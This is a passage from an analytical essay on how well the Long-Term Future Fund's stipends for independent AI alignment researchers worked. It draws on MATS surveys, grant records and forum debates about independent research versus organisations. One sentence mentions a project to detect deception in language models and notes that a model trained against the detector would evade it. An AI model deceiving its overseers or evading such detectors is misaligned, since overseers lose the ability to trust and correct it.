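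The share still working on alignment, 78%, is high, but it covers only the alumni who answered the survey, and more than half did not. The figure for all alumni would be about 36% if every non-respondent had left the field and about 90% if every one had stayed. It is probably below 78%, because people who have moved on have less reason to fill in a survey about their career in alignment.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received responses from 123 people, mostly from later cohorts. It did not give a response rate. Its breakdown by cohort covers 106 of them, in groups of four to 20. The earliest cohort shown is the fourth, with ten respondents. In every group at least 83% reported working at an AI safety organisation, although the accompanying summary gives the range as 50% to 80% or more. MATS warned that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni and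 treated the results as an upper bound on its effect.

These figures cannot replace the missing data on stipends. MATS selected its scholars competitively and gave them mentors, colleagues and, in Berkeley, housing and an office. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni rated mentorship as a significant part of the programme or the most valuable part, and 82% said the same of their peers. Stipend holders had to find their own mentors and peers. Many of the fund's grantees were also at an earlier stage and only wanted to find out whether they were suited to the work.

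Some people, including Bailey and Cunningham, belong to both groups. Some of the 29% working independently in 2024 were probably living on the fund's stipends, so counting them as successes for MATS partly measures the fund's decision to keep paying them. The 2025 survey also lists later funding among its outcomes. A stipend that leads to another stipend may be good value, but the second stipend is weaker evidence of that than a job offer from an employer who has seen the work.

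Some of the people who answered in 2024 were unhappy. One had applied for safety jobs for years, found short grants too stressful and had begun to doubt that they would make a difference. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that friends made at MATS had kept them committed.

### What would have happened anyway

Even a complete list of outcomes would not show what the stipends had caused, because the fund tried to choose people who were likely to do well, and such people often do well without help. Gabriel Mukobi, one of the grantees whose results Zhang and colleagues described, received $40,680 for a master's degree at Stanford and was later accepted by four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. Before the grant, he already had a perfect grade average, experience in alignment research and a student group he had founded. The clearest benefit of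 the grant was that it let him do research instead of part-time jobs and graduate in March instead of June. Alexander Turner had also developed his own research before his first grant.

The managers sometimes guessed what would have happened without a grant, as they did for Joseph Bloom, but nobody seems to have checked those guesses later. MATS asked its alumni, and 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure may overstate the programme's effect, because it includes people who answered only "possibly" and because alumni who enjoyed their two months in Berkeley may have given it too much credit.

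The fund could have run a better test by checking, two years later, what share of applicants just above and just below the bar were working on AI safety. It scored most applications, and these two groups differed little, so the difference in those shares would have been a fair estimate of what a stipend did for a borderline applicant. The higher bar after November 2022 allowed a second comparison, between people funded earlier with scores of 2.0 to 2.5 and later applicants with the same scores who were not funded. The numbers would have been small, and some rejected applicants would have found money elsewhere, but donors would still have learned more from these comparisons than from a list of successes.

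Successes are also easier to find. A paper with a thousand citations turns up in any search, while a person who studied for six months and went back to software engineering usually leaves no public record. Bailey wrote his second account partly for this reason, so that people whose plans were going wrong could compare themselves with something other than the best work in the field. But he had had some success too, with a new job waiting in London. He had planned to leave the field if he both failed to get a job and was refused funding twice, and people who reach that point seldom write about it.

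In 2021 the fund made it even harder to follow its grantees by making public reports on grants optional (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). Few grantees declined a public report at first. *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) mentions two who did, in a period with 34 listed grantees. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the busiest period for stipends, 52 grantees, about one in six, asked for no public report. Their grants totaled $1.41 million and averaged $27,000, compared with $37,000 for all grants in the period. Many others appear in the published list only as "Anonymous".

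Without a grantee's name, nobody outside the fund can look up what came of the money, and most published entries give only a sum and a purpose. A missing report does not imply a failed project, and people had good reasons to want privacy, such as a current employer who did not know they were planning to leave. Over the following 11 months, another 13 grantees, with grants totaling $529,819, opted out entirely, and 25, with grants totaling $790,251, asked for anonymity. By then Zhang had turned slightly against anonymous grants. He suspected that some people asked for anonymity just because a public funding source can be a nuisance. He found this understandable in each case but bad for everyone's ability to judge the fund. At least one other manager disagreed with him.

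## The argument over whether independent research worked

People on LessWrong and the EA Forum had no figures on what grantees went on to do, so they argued about independent research from their own experience and their ideas of how a new field makes progress. Most of them had something at stake, because they lived on grants, gave them out, or ran organisations that competed for the same people and money.

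### The case for setting one's own agenda

John Wentworth argued in detail for independent research in his 2021 guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He had quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things and got his first grant a year later. The LTFF had since supported him more than once. At 29, he chose his own problems and expected to earn about $90,000 that year. A grant application took him about a day.

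Wentworth argued that alignment has no paradigm, meaning that researchers disagree about how to pose the questions as well as how to answer them. He thought the existing approaches were not enough, so the field needed people who were not committed to the strategies of its senior researchers and organisations. He compared the field to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and often addressed rival schools as much as nature. Much of an independent researcher's work likewise consists of explaining why the problem matters, both to get paid and to get useful comments.

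Researchers who are free to choose their own direction do not necessarily find new ideas. Wentworth quoted another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, who had noticed that people looking for an untried direction usually pick the obvious one that everybody has tried. Wentworth's remedy was to use knowledge that others in the field lack, and he had drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He also told applicants to work out the field's most important problems and how they would solve them, and guessed that a large majority of those with clear answers got funded.

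This argument is a good one for a small group. Wentworth was writing for readers with roughly graduate-level technical knowledge who would enjoy having no plan to follow, and he excluded anyone working under a mentor. He hoped to attract postgraduates and adjunct professors because he thought the field had recruited too many undergraduates. The borderline applicants Zhang described, who were just out of university and wanted time to form a view, were close to the opposite of the readers he had in mind. Wentworth did suggest that students apply for money to try a summer project, but as a way to find out what they needed to learn.

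### People or organisations

A post on LessWrong made a broader case for funding individuals. Its model was Emergent Ventures, a grant programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen, who backs people and trusts their judgement about what is important. The post argued that nonprofits whose results are hard to measure can waste money for years, because they lack the feedback that makes a company improve or close. It also argued that people inside a large organisation tend to think alike, so a funder who backs many individuals is more likely to find an unusual idea that works.

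All this depends on choosing the right people. The post's author thought it was easy to tell within an hour how promising someone was, whereas Habryka had found that judging a stranger took far longer. One supporter had given a few thousand dollars each to friends who were short of money while doing important work, and reported very good results. But he already knew them well, and a fund that takes open applications does not know most of its applicants that well.

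A reader then asked why, if individuals were such a good investment, people in alignment commonly believed that most researchers do worse work alone than in an organisation. Another commenter rejected this belief, saying that jobs at AI labs had led many alignment researchers into what was basically capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful, and that many people in academic labs drifted the same way or chased prestige. The commenter said organisations got more reliable output from their staff, but that a large part of it seemed harmful. In the commenter's view, most of the best work came from independent researchers and very small organisations, especially if one counted Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the commenter described as teams of three or four people.

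Counting Redwood and ARC changes the argument, because someone in a team of four has colleagues who know the project and can object to it, while someone working alone on a stipend does not. If the best work comes from such teams, that supports starting small organisations as much as paying individuals. The commenter also admitted that many independent researchers never find traction. A funder looking for a few large successes can accept that, but it matters a lot to someone deciding whether to leave a job.

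### Hobbhahn's "band-aid"

Marius Hobbhahn, a prominent critic of independent research, had received money from the fund. Bergal and colleagues list two grants to him in 2022: $30,103 for research on AI safety and $50,000 to pilot a scheme for getting promising people into the field faster. By September 2023 he was running Apollo Research, a new safety organisation, and he warned readers that this made him biased.

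Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, called independent research a "band-aid" on a much bigger problem, the shortage of jobs. He thought it could be a temporary solution for a few people. In his experience, almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk, and women were less willing than men, although he said his evidence for this was anecdotal. Many people also worked better and had more fun in a team. He guessed there were two to twenty times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure was for those who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one for those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no solid method and based the estimate mainly on the good applicants he had seen organisations and training programmes turn away.

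Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer new groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, including pay, computing and an office. That is roughly three to eight times the LTFF's average grant of about $37,000 between January 2022 and April 2023, though many stipends covered less than a year. He thought founders could start by repeating or extending other people's work, without a brilliant research plan, and that junior researchers could learn to mentor by doing it.

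Hobbhahn's plan also relied on funding much like a stipend. He recommended that two to five people try working together for six months on independent funding before committing to an organisation. The LTFF was already paying for the early stages of what he wanted to see. It had granted $167,480 to a team of four that included Kaarel Hänni, one of the people to whom Hobbhahn said he would give $500,000 or more. The team had met at MATS and was extending a method for finding a direction in a language model's internal activity that represents whether a statement is true. The fund had also given $195,000 to Jessica Rumbelow, another MATS participant, to start an interpretability organisation called Leap Laboratories.

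Other funders were more cautious about new organisations. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research, replied that she had a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to change career. Young and inexperienced founders often brought complications. An LTFF manager guessed that even with twice the money, the fund would support more independent researchers and existing grantees before most new organisations. Most people who could not find a job in 2023 therefore could not get a place in a new organisation either.

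### Theory and real models

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner criticized the kind of research people were doing. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and that hardly any of the 300 were working on the central problem of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. He grouped MIRI with "similar independent researchers" and doubted that abstract work on subjects such as decision theory would help. He thought alignment was a machine learning problem that nobody would solve without experiments on actual models.

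This counts against some of the fund's grants, including the 2019 deconfusion stipends, but not against independent research in general. Aschenbrenner was just as doubtful about the mathematical research at ARC, an organisation run by Paul Christiano, whom he considered the field's most respected figure. One recent paper that excited him had introduced the truth-finding method that Hänni's team was extending on its grant. The independent work on sparse autoencoders was also experimental. He most wanted large projects with budgets in the billions and the world's best machine learning researchers, which no number of stipends could have provided.

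In a discussion with PIBBSS, a research fellowship that the LTFF had supported, Adam Scholl responded to the demand for constant contact with current models. He agreed that work that founds a field usually involves some empirical feedback, but he found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon depending on quick results from the technology of their day. He wondered whether the fellowship would have admitted them. That is a fair question about a selection rule, but it does not help a fund manager tell the next Shannon from the many other people whose theories have had no contact with evidence.

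### Researchers whose efforts do not add up

Nate Soares of MIRI observed that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers would not finish the job in a quarter of the time. He named five people with their own research programmes: Eliezer Yudkowsky (who founded MIRI), Christiano, Wentworth, Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy. In his view, none of them sped up the others' work much. Each capable newcomer tended to start in a new direction, because there were so many possible directions and people could only make progress where they had some intuition to follow.

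Soares did not offer this as a criticism of stipends, though two of the five, Wentworth and Kosoy, were LTFF grantees. He thought new fields often grew this way and called it healthy. He had also tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction, and all had failed. Employing Wentworth and Kosoy at the same organization would not by itself have combined their research.

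Soares's point limits what a funder can buy with more grants. Suppose each researcher's direction has an independent 5% chance of leading to a solution. The chance that at least one direction works is then 40% with ten researchers and 64% with twenty. But if every successful direction takes 30 years, as in Soares's simplified example, the extra ten researchers make a solution more likely but no sooner. In practice some directions take less time than others, so more people would save some time. The benefit also shrinks if grantees choose similar directions, as Shimi warned.

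Soares guessed that research partners and operational support could make one of these leading researchers about twice as fast. The fund's stipends usually came with neither, so an assistant or collaborator might have added as much as a second researcher working separately would have, at least for the strongest grantees.

### The grant to Joseph Bloom

Thomas Larsen, a guest manager who evaluated some of the LTFF's grants, took a position between Wentworth's and Hobbhahn's. He recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom to study decision transformers, neural networks that choose actions the way a language model chooses words. Bloom had already found some of the internal circuits one used in a simple simulated environment. Larsen thought that few people were doing interpretability on systems trained to act and that the work mattered for safety. A reference also ranked Bloom among the top three participants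 in ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers.

Larsen believed people are generally more productive in an organisation than on their own, and he encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at safety organisations. But those jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one. If he didn't, Larsen thought it was better to pay him to do research than to lose his work. He expected that without the grant Bloom would look for other funding first and then for a job as a research engineer.

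The argument depends on jobs being scarce, which Hobbhahn's hiring experience supported, so it gets weaker as employers expand. It assumes that Hobbhahn's criticism is mostly right, and it doesn't require Wentworth's claim that independence suits the problem. It leaves out what Bloom would have done if he had found neither money nor a job.

When the fund published the grant, Bergal and colleagues added that Bloom had since received more funding and that an Anthropic research update had mentioned his work. This is a good sign for Bloom, but the later funding makes the fund's contribution less certain. If another funder was willing to pay him soon afterwards, one might have been willing to do so the first time.

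Larsen was also willing to back research whose direction he doubted. He thought Hänni's project might at best help developers notice deception, and that its detector would stop working if they trained a model against it. None of the four had an established research record. Strong references, including one from Wentworth, changed his mind.

### Mentors and money

Wentworth admitted that experienced researchers ignore most posts by newcomers, partly because there are too many to read. He advised newcomers to write to them and ask for comments, since people are much more likely to comment when asked. This can get a researcher a useful opinion on a draft, but it does not replace a supervisor who sees the work every week and can stop a bad project early. The high value that MATS alumni placed on their mentors and peers is better evidence of how much such support matters, although they had chosen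 a programme that offered both.

Beginners also faced a circular problem, which *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* (2022) described. MIRI and other organisations turned away people who were not good enough yet, and people had to study for a long time before they could win a grant. An upskilling grant was one way out. But Caleb Parikh noted, when he wrote up the grant to MATS, that the programme gave people fewer natural routes into a managed job than an internship at an organisation would. Many scholars moved on to LTFF grants, some with the same mentor, and they often became independent because that was the next step after training, without any particular belief in setting their own agenda.

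Unstable income was the clearest disadvantage. One EA Forum user who lived partly on grants said that funders do not like to pay far in advance and want to see results from the last grant before they approve another. Because results, applications and payments all take time, even a successful researcher could spend months not knowing whether there would be a gap in funding. Many people also felt pressure to ask for as little as possible, which made the gaps harder to get through. This user coped by taking contract work and treating funders as one client among several.

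Wentworth had found the same system easy to live with, but he was writing in 2021, when the fund complained that it had too few good projects to support. Two years later it was putting approved grants on hold. Longer grants with earlier renewal decisions would have reduced the insecurity, but the fund would have had to commit money before seeing results.

### Models, computing and AI tools

By 2025, the need for access to advanced models had become a stronger argument against working alone. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published late that year, reported that training a frontier model required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Transformer, which covers AI, is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers felt they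 had to join a company to work on the best models. Some employees, however, had little more access than academics did.

A small organisation can sometimes negotiate access to a lab's models. ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, had free use of several labs' models for its evaluations and other research. An unknown researcher on a six-month stipend had less to offer a lab. Much useful work doesn't need this access. Bloom's circuits and the sparse autoencoders, for example, both came from small models. The disadvantage is greatest for researchers who want to study how the newest systems behave.

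The fund had paid for early attempts to make individual researchers more productive with AI. In 2022 it gave Jacques Thibodeau $22,000 to continue building a dataset and a tool to speed up alignment research, and Jan Kirchner $10,000 for work on language models as research tools. AI systems that write code and run experiments help people working alone most with tasks that used to require an engineer, such as the work Bailey did for his collaborator on his second grant. Independent researchers can do more with these systems than they could in 2019, but laboratories use them too, with far more computing power. The systems also don't help researchers pay rent or get access to unreleased models, and they make it easier to spend six months on a badly chosen question while producing an impressive amount of work.

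### Variety of ideas and the pull of the labs

Researchers without an employer still depended on the community that paid them. Transformer described a field in which a small circle of donors funded many of the training programmes and nonprofits, and researchers and funders often shared offices, friends and homes. It gave mechanistic interpretability as an example of the result. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods.

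This counts against Wentworth's argument, since several of the fund's best-known grantees had moved into interpretability. A stipend lets people choose an unusual direction, but those who need a renewal, a reference or a job have good reason to choose a popular one. Habryka's support for Turner's work, despite his doubts about it, shows that a fund manager can counteract this incentive, but a fund has to do so deliberately.

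The claim that labs pull safety researchers into capabilities work is harder to test. The commenter who made it gave no names or numbers. Another reader knew a promising researcher who had joined a lab and was now writing a document to persuade colleagues which research was important. The reader thought this was better than capabilities work, but said it had replaced research that seemed promising. *What just happened?* blames the alignment community as a whole for letting the boundary between safety and capabilities work erode because its members were too afraid to criticise powerful people in public.

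Labs can also influence research without changing anyone's job. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff closely reviewed papers before publication, mostly out of concern for how they would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and later ran ARC, remembered being fairly well protected from commercial pressure, but thought this would be harder now.

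The usual reply is that somebody has to do alignment research where the models are built. *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, career advice from 2023, argued that many roles at leading labs were probably among the most impactful in the world, without taking a position on which labs deserved support. Independent researchers also need labs to use their results, and one critic of MATS thought labs would ignore even a brilliant idea from outside, partly for social reasons. The spread of sparse autoencoders is some evidence against a claim that strong, but Anthropic was already working on the same method.

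Some independent researchers were building their own teams. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his new group, Dovetail, told Transformer it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet".
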